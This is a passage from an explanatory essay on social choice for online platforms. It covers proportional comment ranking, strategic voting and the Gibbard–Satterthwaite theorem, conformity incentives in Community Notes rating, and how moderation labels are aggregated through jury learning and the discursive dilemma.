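If a score gives zero to comments that nobody approves, requiring JR can reduce the maximum total score for k places by at most a factor of k, so a factor of three is the worst possible for three places. Any comment with at least one supporter can be part of some list that satisfies JR, so the site can always keep its top scorer, which supplies at least 1/k of the maximum total. When the score is the number of approvals, earlier work found that the worst-case factor grows only with the square root of k. When software scores a comment's text without looking at votes, the factor has no upper limit, because the software might give almost zero to every comment that a group likes.

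These worst cases become much less severe when users fall into a few groups that agree internally. Suppose everybody belongs to one of g groups, and each group has a comment that all its members approve. The site can reserve one place for each group, which represents everyone, and fill the other k − g places with the highest-scoring comments. The list then keeps at least (k − g)/k of the maximum score, so the price is at most

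k / (k − g)

For ten places and two groups, k/(k − g) is 10/8, or 1.25. Revel and colleagues also prove a similar bound for groups whose members only roughly agree. This second bound holds with high probability and gets closer to k/(k − g) as the groups become more uniform.

Finding the best list that satisfies JR can be very slow, so they use a greedy algorithm with two stages:

1. It looks for comments that at least n/k still-unrepresented users approve, adds the one with the most such users, and repeats until there are none left.
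2. It fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

In the opening example, the first stage adds one comment for each camp. If the score is the number of approvals, the second stage gives all the remaining places to the 60, so the 40 get only one. The algorithm guarantees only JR, and Revel and colleagues suggest testing stronger conditions such as EJR+ in future work.

### A test on comments about campus protests

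Revel and colleagues tried the algorithm on comments from two Remesh sessions in the summer of 2024, in which a representative sample of Americans answered ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble. Each question had 105 to 310 participants. For each question, the researchers chose eight comments using each of three scores. The first was a comment's number of approvals. The second, a bridging score, was the lowest of its approval rates among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The third came from Google's Perspective API, software that rates a comment's wording for qualities such as respect, curiosity and reasoning.

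| Score | Users with no approved comment, without JR | With JR | Questions where the original list already satisfied JR | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 | 1.05 |
| Bridging | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 4% | 2% | 10 of 10 | 1.18 |

The algorithm never needed more than two comments to satisfy JR, which helps explain the low prices. The figure of 1.18 is probably too high, because the paper's results for the individual questions average about 1.12. Even 1.12 overstates the price of JR, which was 1 because the original Perspective lists all satisfied JR already. The algorithm lost points only because it reserved places without checking those lists. A site could avoid this loss by checking its original list first.

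The bridging lists did surprisingly badly, leaving 15 per cent of users without a comment they approved, even though the listed comments had some support from each of three political groups. The success of the Perspective lists may be partly an artefact, because Remesh's software may predict more agreement with longer comments, which also tend to score higher on the Perspective API.

Those predictions matter because participants voted on only a small share of the comments. The researchers used Remesh's estimates of how each person would have voted on the rest, and counted an estimated probability of agreement above one half as an approval. The finding that representation required little sacrifice therefore rests partly on predicted votes. The researchers also re-ranked stored comments without showing the new lists to anybody, so the test can't show how readers would react.

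JR has the advantage that the site doesn't need to know anyone's politics, race or gender, because it identifies groups from the votes. A method that uses such labels can protect people whom JR overlooks. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (Cissé and Mouhoub, 2026) found that Borda-based methods recommended no women from a database of computer-science authors. JR would not necessarily correct this, since it protects voters rather than the people they vote on. The paper's own method, which uses gender labels, gave the smallest gap between men and women on that database but did not reduce the gap on a dating site.

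### When most votes are missing

Few people will vote on hundreds of comments. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in a Polis discussion about ride-sharing in Taiwan submitted 197 comments but voted on only 10.57 each on average. Such sparse votes are enough to estimate each comment's popularity, but representation also depends on whether the same people support different comments.

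Suppose half the users approve only comment A, and the other half approve both B and C. A representative list of two comments must include A. But all three have 50 per cent approval, so if nobody votes on more than one of them, the votes don't distinguish A from the other two. Picking two at random would leave A out a third of the time. To avoid this, some users must vote on at least two of these comments, but the site's operators don't know in advance which pairs matter, and a discussion with 197 comments has 19,306 pairs.

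For longer lists, the site may need people's votes on larger combinations of comments. Halpern and colleagues prove that if a site decides in advance which comments to show people, the number of participants needed to guarantee justified representation (JR) can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the number of comments would then require about 2,000 times as many participants.

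One solution is to use earlier votes to decide which comments to show next. The site keeps a provisional list and asks each new participant to vote on the comments in it and some others. From these votes it estimates how much replacing a listed comment with another would raise the list's score under proportional approval voting, and it makes the swaps that help. For a list of fixed length, the number of participants needed to satisfy EJR with high probability grows only slightly faster than the number of comments. The number of participants still rises steeply with the length of the list, and each one has to vote on more comments than the list contains.

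Halpern and colleagues tested a version that needs fewer votes on 13 Polis datasets, with lists of five, seven and ten comments and 20 votes from each participant. In 83 per cent of trials, its list met a condition that guarantees EJR. Lists of the most approved comments, chosen using everybody's votes, met it in 62 per cent. A list can satisfy EJR without meeting the condition, so both figures may understate how often the lists satisfied EJR.

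They also combined votes from two Reddit communities, r/politics and r/Conservative. When they picked the ten most approved comments, about a quarter of users approved at most one of the ten. With the proportional method and complete votes, fewer than 10 per cent did.

The tests used predicted votes because the researchers couldn't go back and question the original Polis participants. A live system could collect the votes it needed only if it controlled which comments people saw. Comments that arrived late might also get too few votes for the guarantee to cover them.

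Later work tries to maximise coverage, the number of people who approve at least one chosen comment. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, tested this on 18 Polis datasets and 100 simulated ones, with eight places to fill. When each participant voted on about 20 comments, their algorithms achieved 85 to 95 per cent of the coverage possible with complete votes, although guaranteeing a good result in theory required far more votes. When one vote in ten was also wrong, this fell to 70 to 80 per cent, but it returned to 85 to 95 per cent when participants voted on five batches of comments. Coverage is easier to achieve than proportionality, but once a group of 60 has one comment it approves, a second adds nothing to coverage. Grossi notes that research on choosing representative sets of comments is still almost entirely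 academic.

### Hostile and false comments

A serious objection to proportionality is that it gives hateful or false comments a share of the list. JR depends only on approvals, so if ten of the hundred users approve an insulting comment and nothing else, that comment must get one of the ten places. Under EJR, if twenty users approve the same two insulting comments and nothing else, both comments must get places.

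But JR doesn't guarantee a place to any particular comment. If even one of the ten also approves a civil comment on the list, the group counts as represented. A site could also give the group's place to the mildest comment that all the group's members approve. The greedy algorithm doesn't do this, because its first stage selects comments only by their number of supporters.

A site can also remove abusive comments before counting the votes, but users who agree only on the removed comments then have no claim to representation under JR. Representation therefore depends on the removal rules, which can silence the minorities that JR is supposed to protect. Revel and colleagues cite research showing that civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African-American English and comments about encounters with racism. In the Remesh test, civil wording and representation went together,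 but participants were answering a researcher's questions, so the result is weak evidence about open forums with organised trolls.

The objection to proportional ranking is strongest when a question has a factual answer. If a fifth of users believe that a vaccine contains microchips, that is no reason to give the claim a fifth of the places in a list of medical answers. Proportionality is a fair way to divide attention among people who want different things, but it doesn't make their factual beliefs more accurate. It does suit a summary of what participants think, because leaving out the views of a fifth of them would misinform readers.

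Proportional lists limit abuse by what Skowron and colleagues call "noisy minorities", small groups that flood a site with posts and so appear more popular than they are. Under EJR, ten of the hundred users can claim only one place in ten, whether they write two comments or two hundred. But the site counts accounts rather than people, so if those ten users ran thirty accounts between them, it would count 120 users, and the group could claim two places.

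## Can people gain by misreporting their views?

A user can sometimes get a better result from a vote by casting a false ballot, even without extra accounts. Suppose three users rank four posts, and the site uses the Borda count, so a first place is worth three points. Ann ranks the posts A, B, C, D. Ben and Cara both rank them C, B, D, A.

| Ann's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
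| A, B, C, D (honest) | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | C |
| B, A, D, C (false) | 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | B |

Ann prefers B to C, so she gains by lying. On her false ballot, she gives up on A, which had no chance of winning, and ranks C last even though she prefers it to D.

In a larger vote, one ballot rarely changes the winner, but a small group of voters can. In the pinned-post example, with its hundred ballots, five or six people are enough.

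| Rule | Honest winner | Who misreports | False ballot | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | C | 6 of the 18 who rank B, A, C | A first | A |
| Borda | B | 6 of the 33 who rank A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| Kemeny | A | 5 of the 18 who rank B, A, C | B, C, A | B |

Everyone who misreports in the table prefers the new winner to the old one. Under instant runoff, no group could improve its result on these ballots without a favorable tie-break.

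Lying can also backfire. If 18 or more of the 33 users cast the false Borda ballot, C would overtake A, and they would get the post they like least. To lie safely, users need to know roughly how other people will vote and how many of their allies will lie too.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, however the others vote. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that very few rules are. Their theorem covers every rule that

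- accepts any ranking from any voter,
- always returns exactly one winner, without using chance, and
- lets at least three alternatives win.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

The case of two users and three posts shows why. Once Ann's ballot is fixed, the posts that Ben's vote could make win form his menu. Under a strategyproof rule, Ben always gets his favourite post on the menu, since otherwise he could gain by casting a ballot that makes it win.

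If both users rank the same post first, it must win. Some pair of ballots makes that post win. If Ann replaces her ballot with one that ranks the post first, it still wins, because otherwise she would gain by switching back. The same is true when Ben then replaces his. Ann's favourite is therefore always on Ben's menu, because he can make it win by ranking it first too.

The rest of the menu depends only on which post Ann puts first. Suppose two of her possible ballots both put A first, but only one of them leaves C on the menu. If Ben ranks the posts C, A, B, he gets C with that ballot and A with the other. Ann would then gain by casting the ballot that gives A, even when the other one states her true views.

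Suppose Ann's favourite is A and the menu contains A and B but not C. If Ann ranks the posts A, C, B and Ben ranks them C, B, A, then B wins. But if Ann had put C first, as Ben did, C would have won, and she prefers C to B. A menu of two posts is therefore impossible, so Ben's menu contains either Ann's favourite alone or all three posts.

The menu can't switch between the two, either. Suppose it is A alone when Ann puts A first but all three posts when she puts B first. If she ranks B, A, C and Ben puts C first, C wins, but she could get A, which she prefers to C, by falsely putting it first. So either the menu is always Ann's favourite alone, which makes her the dictator, or it is always all three posts, which makes Ben the dictator. The result extends to more users and more posts.

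Gibbard and Satterthwaite themselves used Arrow's theorem. A strategyproof rule can be turned into a ranking of all the posts, in which A ranks above B if A wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot in each user's original order. This ranking satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and Arrow's other conditions, so it has a dictator, and so does the original rule. In the false ballots above, each liar keeps the old and new winners in their true order, yet the group's choice between them changes, which violates IIA.

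Majority rule is strategyproof when there are only two possible winners. When there are more, the theorem guarantees only that somebody could gain by misreporting in at least one profile. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether the person would know enough to do it. Using ratings doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard also proved a version for ballots of any kind. A designer who wants to limit lying can restrict the question, use chance, make a useful lie hard to find or reduce what a lie can achieve.

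### Medians, lotteries and hard problems

If users' preferences are single-peaked, the median is strategyproof. The five users' ideal limits on daily comments are 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. If the site used the average, 37, the user who wants 50 could report 115 and get 50. Under the median, the limit is 20, and that user can't raise it, because reporting 20 or more leaves it unchanged and reporting less lowers it.

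In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that a designer can vary this rule by adding fixed votes to the real ones. For five users, the site adds four fixed votes and takes the median of all nine. If all four are at 30, the limit stays at 30 unless every user wants it lower or every user wants it higher. Moulin considered rules that use only people's ideals, treat everyone alike and never produce a limit that everyone would move in the same direction. He proved that the strategyproof rules among them are exactly those of this form.

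The drawbacks are that the median ignores how far away the other users' ideals are, and that it requires the options to lie on a single line. A site could take separate medians for the number of comments and their length, but this prevents users from gaining by lying only if nobody's ideal for one depends on the other. If users would accept more comments provided they were short, they can again gain by lying. Kim Border and James Jordan proved in 1983 that, for a broad class of such preferences, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimous wishes has a dictator.

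A lottery can remove the incentive to lie even when views don't fall along a line. The site draws one ballot at random, and that ballot's first choice wins. Because a ballot affects the result only if the site draws it, users do best to rank their true favourite first. Gibbard showed that, with three or more alternatives, lotteries of this kind are the only strategyproof ones that never choose a post everybody ranks below the same alternative.

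On the hundred ballots, C would win 38 per cent of the time, although 51 users rank it last. B would win 29 per cent of the time, although 80 users rank it first or second, because the lottery ignores second choices. The lottery would at least give each group its share of days if the site pinned a new post every day, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to call a post misleading.

Another idea is to choose a rule under which a useful lie is hard to compute. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed this in 1989, and Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved that finding such a lie under instant runoff is NP-hard for a single voter, even one who knows every other ballot. But this hardness concerns the worst cases with many candidates, so it is a weak protection for a short list. With three posts, a voter has only six ballots to try, and later research found that simple methods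 often work on typical sets of ballots.

### Capping each person's influence

Because people will sometimes lie, a site can also limit the damage they do. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) defines a cap, L, on how much any item's score can change when one voter's ratings are removed. Ten malicious voters can then together move a score by at most 10L.

Neither the average nor the median has such a cap. A large site has many items that no honest person has rated, and a single malicious rating then sets both the average and the median. Allouah and colleagues replace the median with the score z that minimises

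z²/(2L) + Σ|z − sᵤ|

where sᵤ is user u's rating. The first term pulls the score towards zero, and each rating pulls it the other way with a fixed strength, however extreme the rating is. If L is 0.1 and one person rates an item 1,000, its score is only 0.1. If everybody rates it 1, its score rises by 0.1 per person until it reaches 1 with the tenth.

The cap also limits the influence of honest people. Halving it to 0.05 would require twenty of them to agree before the score reached 1. More people are needed when they use rating scales differently, because the software has to find a common scale before combining their scores. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the guarantee that Allouah and colleagues prove for their full method requires 1,280 ratings per item when L is 0.1. This is enough for any pattern of missing ratings that lets the software compare every pair of voters,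 so a typical case may need far fewer.

In a test on artificial data with 150 voters and 300 items, a cap of 0.1 made the results only slightly less accurate when everyone was honest and much more accurate when some voters were malicious. The paper does not establish whether the method is strategyproof. A cap limits how much someone can gain by lying, but it does not make honesty the best strategy, and a person with twenty accounts gets twenty times the allowance.

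### Rewards for agreeing

Some sites reward people whose ratings match the final result, which gives raters a reason to report what they expect others to say instead of what they think. On Community Notes, a contributor's Rating Impact rises when their ratings match the result and falls when they don't. In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors could write notes only once their score had reached five. According to Social Media Today, they earn points by rating a note before it has a status. This prevents them from copying the result but still rewards them for guessing it.

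A contributor may find a note helpful but expect most people to reject it. If most people do reject it, an honest rating lowers the contributor's score and a false one raises it. People with minority views face this choice more often.

In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that raters had responded to this incentive. They ran X's published code on the public ratings week by week and compared the results before and after 1 October 2022.

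| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance of those raters from the centre | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, for 1,202 continuing raters | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Error in predicting the next week's ratings (mean squared) | 0.093 | 0.163 |

Viewpoint match is the rater factor multiplied by the note factor. Before October, it predicted the 1,202 raters' ratings well. Afterwards it predicted them much less well, as it would if people had begun to rate against their own side to match the expected result.

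Minority raters also seemed to avoid arguments. The share of their ratings that went to controversial topics fell by 7.5 percentage points compared with other raters, although they didn't rate fewer notes overall. But the list of topics is questionable, since it classes the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate change as uncontroversial.

Alimohammadi and colleagues explain these patterns with a model in which each contributor compromises between honesty and safety:

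reported rating = w × own view + (1 − w) × expected result

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and is lower for more controversial notes, where disagreeing seems riskier. If a contributor's own view of a note is 0.2 and they expect a result of 0.8, they report 0.35 when w is 0.75 and 0.5 when w is 0.5.

If w is always 1, the note-scoring model finds each note's true helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If people conform, some notes' scores stay wrong however many ratings arrive, because everyone's reports lean towards the same guess. The model also underestimates the size of the minority, because it places the minority's more moderate members on the majority's side of the scale. These results show what effects conformity would have, but they don't show that people conformed.

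### What else changed that autumn?

The policy's timing is a problem for the evidence about the 1,202 continuing raters. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) quotes a 21 December announcement that extended the requirement from new contributors to everyone. The ratings in the correlation test end on 1 January 2023, so for most of the "after" period, people who had joined before September didn't need Rating Impact to write notes. They may have cared about their scores anyway, or expected the rule to apply to them eventually, but the requirement can't easily explain a fall that began in October.

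Raters may also have been rewarded for agreement before the policy. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes the filter that ignores raters whose ratings match too few outcomes, and its rules for counting matches refer to dates in May 2022. A rater who wanted to influence the results might therefore have had a reason to conform before September.

Meanwhile, the programme was changing quickly. *Twitter is making its crowdsourced fact-checks visible to all U.S. users*, a news report from that October, said the pilot had about 15,000 contributors and planned to add around 1,000 a week, which would have roughly doubled the number by the end of the year. Elon Musk bought the company in late October and renamed the programme, and notes became visible worldwide in December. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about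 the time of the new policy.

Any of these changes could move the estimates without anyone conforming. The software places raters relative to one another, so an influx of newcomers can shift the position of a long-standing rater whose behavior hasn't changed. New contributors also write about new subjects, and if more notes are about scams and fewer about politics, raters' viewpoints will explain less of how they rate notes. Newcomers' short histories also make their ratings harder to predict. The correlation could also have fallen because raters learned to judge notes on their merits, which would be an improvement.

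Comparing older and newer contributors gives more persuasive evidence. Among people who joined before October, the minority share fell from 31.4 per cent in the autumn to 24.8 per cent after 1 January 2023. Among those who joined between October and January, it barely changed, from 50.3 to 49.5 per cent. This is consistent with the December extension having caused the fall, because newcomers had faced the requirement from the start. But the fall among older contributors was only 3 points when Alimohammadi and colleagues used X's 2025 code instead of its 2022 code. Growth may also have affected the two groups differently.

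The ratings changed, but the evidence that the policy caused the change is only suggestive. X could test this directly by letting a random group of new contributors write notes without earning points and comparing their ratings with those of other new contributors.

### Judging raters by consistency or by quality

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree with the result. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each person's ratings typically fall from its predictions, and then refits the model with each person weighted by 1 divided by their average squared error. Someone whose ratings are typically off by 0.1 gets nine times the weight of someone typically off by 0.3. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority can therefore keep their influence.

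This lowered the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7 per cent and the median error by 28 per cent on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024. Alimohammadi and colleagues also prove that these weights give the most precise scores of any fixed weights on raters, but the proof assumes that people rate honestly. They leave open whether the new weights would make people more honest.

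Goyal and colleagues object that a rater can be predictable without being perceptive. Partisans who always vote with one side are very predictable once their side is known, and so is someone who rates every note helpful, while a thoughtful moderate may be hard to predict. In ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the researchers found that weights of this kind rose sharply with how extreme a rater's viewpoint was. A system designed to protect minority views could therefore give the most influence to partisans on both sides.

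Their own method adds one number per rater, qᵤ, to the Community Notes formula:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + qᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

This number measures how strongly a person's ratings follow a note's estimated quality, iₙ, after the model has allowed for their leniency and viewpoint. It starts at 1, the value the existing formula gives everybody, and can't fall below zero. In the fitted model, the rater at the 1st percentile had 0.48 times the standard influence and the rater at the 99th had 1.45 times. These differences are modest, but they seem to reflect a real trait. When Goyal and colleagues randomly split each person's ratings in half and measured the trait in each half, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.41 overall and 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings.

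The method's practical benefit is speed, since it needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than the existing model to reach the same accuracy on notes that eventually had at least 200 ratings. Goyal and colleagues point out that this test judged each model against its own later estimates, so a model that quickly settled on the wrong answer would have done well. They therefore also tested the models on artificial ratings of notes whose quality was known. When half the raters ignored quality, the new method's error was 37 per cent lower than the existing model's. But these ratings came from the same kind of formula that the new method assumes, so the test favoured it.

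Unequal weights could also make the system harder to manipulate. In *Gaming Consensus*, researchers from Stanford and X found that coordinated ratings could lift some lower-quality notes above the threshold for display, and X has since deployed fixes. Goyal and colleagues simulated campaigns to suppress good notes and found that their weights reduced the effect on the targeted notes' scores by 8 to 39 per cent. They acknowledge that a reputation score gives people something new to manipulate.

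One argument for giving raters unequal influence is that Community Notes is estimating how helpful a note is, not dividing power among voters. On this view, raters are like members of a central bank committee making forecasts, except that the committee can eventually check its forecasts against the economy, while Community Notes can check a rater only against other raters.

That raises the objection that qᵤ measures conformity. Suppose a rater's adjusted ratings of four notes are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the crowd's estimates are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Without the penalty that pulls qᵤ towards 1, the disagreement on the fourth note lowers qᵤ to 0.5. If the rater is an expert who noticed something everyone else missed, they lose half their influence even though they were right.

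Goyal and colleagues reply that the model attributes political disagreement to viewpoint, so partisans don't lose influence just for being partisan. The data support this, with average weights of 0.976 and 1.009 on the two sides of the scale and only slightly lower weights for more extreme raters. The researchers add that an expert will regain influence once the crowd comes to agree. In the example, qᵤ returns to 1 if the crowd's estimate for the fourth note rises to 0.5, but the expert's weight does not recover if the crowd never changes its view.

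The reply also works only for disagreements that the model captures. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second line of disagreement among raters, possibly about trust in institutions, that X's single viewpoint scale misses. Raters in the minority on that line could look like poor judges of quality when they only hold a different view. Goyal and colleagues repeated their tests with two viewpoint factors and still saved about a quarter of the ratings. They didn't report whether raters in the minority on the second factor had the lower weights that the objection predicts.

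## When moderators disagree about a post, whose judgement counts?

A Community Notes rater who disagrees with the crowd may lose some influence, while someone who labels comments to train moderation software usually has no influence on a comment if the other labellers outvote them.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, describe how companies usually train a classifier, a program that sorts comments into categories. A company pays several people to label each comment in a large collection as, say, toxic or not toxic. It keeps only the majority's label for each comment, then trains the classifier to predict the majority's label for new comments.

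Taking the majority label makes sense if labellers differ only because they make random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. But it also erases disagreement that isn't a mistake. Suppose a fifth of a large pool of labellers belong to a group that always finds a certain kind of joke toxic, and nobody else does. If five random people label each joke, the group has a majority on only about 6 per cent of the jokes. The classifier learns that such jokes are almost always acceptable, so the group's view has no effect on its decisions. Using more labellers per joke makes this worse, because with 25 the group would have a majority on fewer than one joke in a thousand.

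Keeping every label doesn't solve the problem if the classifier still has to give a single answer. As Gordon and colleagues point out, the classifier then makes the fewest errors by agreeing with the largest group.

### How much do people disagree?

Gordon and colleagues used about 107,000 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, raters disagreed with each other 35.9 per cent of the time. The comments were chosen to include many contested ones, so the rate for ordinary posts is probably lower.

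Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed answers from the same collection, given by 16,221 Americans who had also said whether each comment should be removed. They compared people who judged the same comments, controlling for age, education and politics. The predicted chance of wanting a comment removed was 39 per cent for Asian respondents, 35 per cent for Black respondents and 33 per cent for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for White respondents. It was 33 per cent for women and 30 per cent for men. These gaps are small compared with the disagreement between individuals, but averages can hide larger gaps on particular kinds of comment.

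*ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated comments about some groups as less toxic than the groups' own members did, but rated comments about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Attitudes also vary within communities, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes in the case of slurs that some members have reclaimed.

Some disagreement could still be carelessness. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested this on HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. In 42.6 per cent of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. HateXplain records which words each person highlighted to justify their label. In 58 per cent of the pairs who disagreed on these borderline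 posts, more than half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. These pairs had apparently noticed mostly the same words but disagreed about whether they amounted to hate speech. The data don't show whether such differences reflect culture or personal taste, because HateXplain doesn't record who the labellers were.

A classifier trained on the majority labels was about 80 per cent accurate on posts where all three people agreed and 58 per cent accurate on posts where they split two to one. Some drop is unavoidable when the "correct" answer is only the majority's view. More worryingly, when the classifier got a split post wrong, it was still 71 per cent confident on average, so its confidence was little help in identifying posts that people disagreed about.

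### From user juries to simulated ones

One alternative is to let a jury of users decide, as platforms including League of Legends and Weibo have done. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested whether people would accept the authority of such juries. They showed 93 American Facebook users decisions on contentious posts and randomly attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. On a legitimacy scale from 5 to 25, expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Whether people agreed with the decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it. The sample was small, and no real jury was involved, but the result suggests that few people who dislike a decision will accept it because a jury made it.

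Jury learning replaces the users with predictions of how particular people would vote. It has three stages:

1. A model learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would rate a new comment. It uses the comment's text, the person's earlier ratings and facts such as their race, gender and politics.
2. The site's operator fills twelve seats by describing the jurors, for example four Black women, four conservatives and four people aged over 60.
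3. The software draws real labellers who fit these descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and uses the median of their averages as the verdict.

The make-up of the jury can decide whether a comment stays up. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is at least 1, and the model predicts ratings of 0.5 from one group and 1.6 from another. Six jurors from each group give an average of 1.05, so the comment counts as toxic. Replacing one juror from the second group with one from the first lowers the average to 0.96, and the comment stays up. The software can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. It can also vary the jury by subject, for example by including more women for comments about women.

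This rule deliberately violates anonymity. If a group makes up a tenth of the labellers and the operator gives it half the seats, each of its members counts nine times as much as anyone outside it. The operator can use this power to protect people whom a majority would ignore, or to exclude them. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the make-up of every jury.

In one study, moderators from Discord and Reddit designed juries for an imaginary platform, and the analysis covered the choices of 16 moderators. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the original labellers. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6 per cent of comments, and those comments were more divisive than the rest.

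*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, attributes this change to the make-up of the juries. But the comparison also involved two different models. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted the average ratings of unselected labellers more accurately than the standard classifier did, with a typical error of 0.27 points compared with 0.41, so some verdicts would probably have changed even if nobody had chosen the jurors. To isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, the researchers would need to run their own model with a jury that matched the original labellers.

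### What have later studies found?

Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators with different backgrounds. In the main version, one randomly chosen team member who had rated a comment decided whether to remove it. They measured how much these removals lowered the average toxicity of the remaining comments, as rated by each group. As the share of men on the team rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the reduction in women's ratings fell from 22.5 to 12 per cent.

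A team that mirrored the population did not protect every group equally. LGB users got as much protection as other users only when about 40 per cent of the moderators were LGB, or roughly 70 per cent when a majority of five moderators decided instead. Under this majority rule, about 60 per cent of the moderators had to be Black for Black users to get as much protection as White users.

Majority voting makes a comment less likely to be removed when only a minority of moderators object to it. If a tenth of moderators would remove a comment and the rest would keep it, one moderator drawn at random removes it 10 per cent of the time, but a randomly drawn panel of five that decides by majority removes it less than 1 per cent of the time. Drawing one moderator gives each group decisions in proportion to its size, like the random-ballot lottery, but two identical comments can get different verdicts.

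The two LGB figures aren't strictly comparable, because each comment had only about five real ratings and the researchers had to predict the other votes for the majority rule. Their measure also gives no direct weight to the interests of people who wanted to post or read the removed comments. Even so, the simulation supports the main idea of jury learning, that a small group may need more seats than its share of the population would give it.

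Demographic labels may not be a good way to choose whose judgements count. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings in five collections of texts, with 2,614 raters in all. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, but giving it the rater's identity improved them much more. Neither helped noticeably for people whose ratings the model had never seen. Demographic details had helped mainly when someone's combination of traits was unusual enough to identify them.

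Jury learning partly avoids this problem because it draws real labellers with known ratings instead of inventing a typical member of a group. In Gordon and colleagues' own test, adding group information cut the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.90 to 0.81 points, and adding each person's identity cut it to 0.61. But a jury seat labelled "Black woman" still represents the Black women who labelled the data, and may not represent others.

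Researchers still disagree about how useful demographics are. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found them useful for judging toxic content. An earlier study led by Orlikowski had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a newer model that predicts ratings at least as well as jury learning and trains about twice as fast. Its clearest gain was on conversations that raters often disagreed about. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) also considers which group a comment targets.

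Predicting individuals' judgements more accurately does little to help a minority if the software then averages the predictions. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 106 HateXplain labellers and averaged the results. On disputed posts, the average matched the outvoted labeller's judgement 31 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the ordinary classifier. However, the averaged system was less confident in its mistakes, which could help a site decide which posts to send to a human.

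Muhumuza and colleagues also recommend recruiting labellers from the communities that hateful posts target. They acknowledge that reading abuse about themselves all day is a burden on these labellers, and call for fair pay, clear warnings and mental-health support.

### Voting on the reasons or on the result

Even a well-chosen panel can contradict itself. Suppose a site removes a post only if it is both false and harmful, and three moderators judge one post as follows.

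| Moderator | False? | Harmful? | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each moderator is consistent, but a majority finds the post false, a majority finds it harmful, and a majority still votes to keep it. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and show that it can be even starker. In one of their examples, three workers will give up a pay rise to fund a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though a majority accepts each condition.

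List and Pettit prove that majority voting is not the only method with this problem. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the combined claim that both are true, and its denial. No procedure can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- Universal domain: it accepts every combination of consistent individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it treats everyone alike.
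- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on people's judgements of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts either the combined claim or its denial, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from its other judgements.

The three moderators are enough to show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a claim can depend only on how many people accept it. Two moderators accept "false", two accept "harmful" and two accept "not both". If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three claims, which contradict one another. If two votes aren't enough, the group rejects "not both", so it has to accept that the post is both false and harmful. But then it has to accept "false", even though two votes weren't enough.

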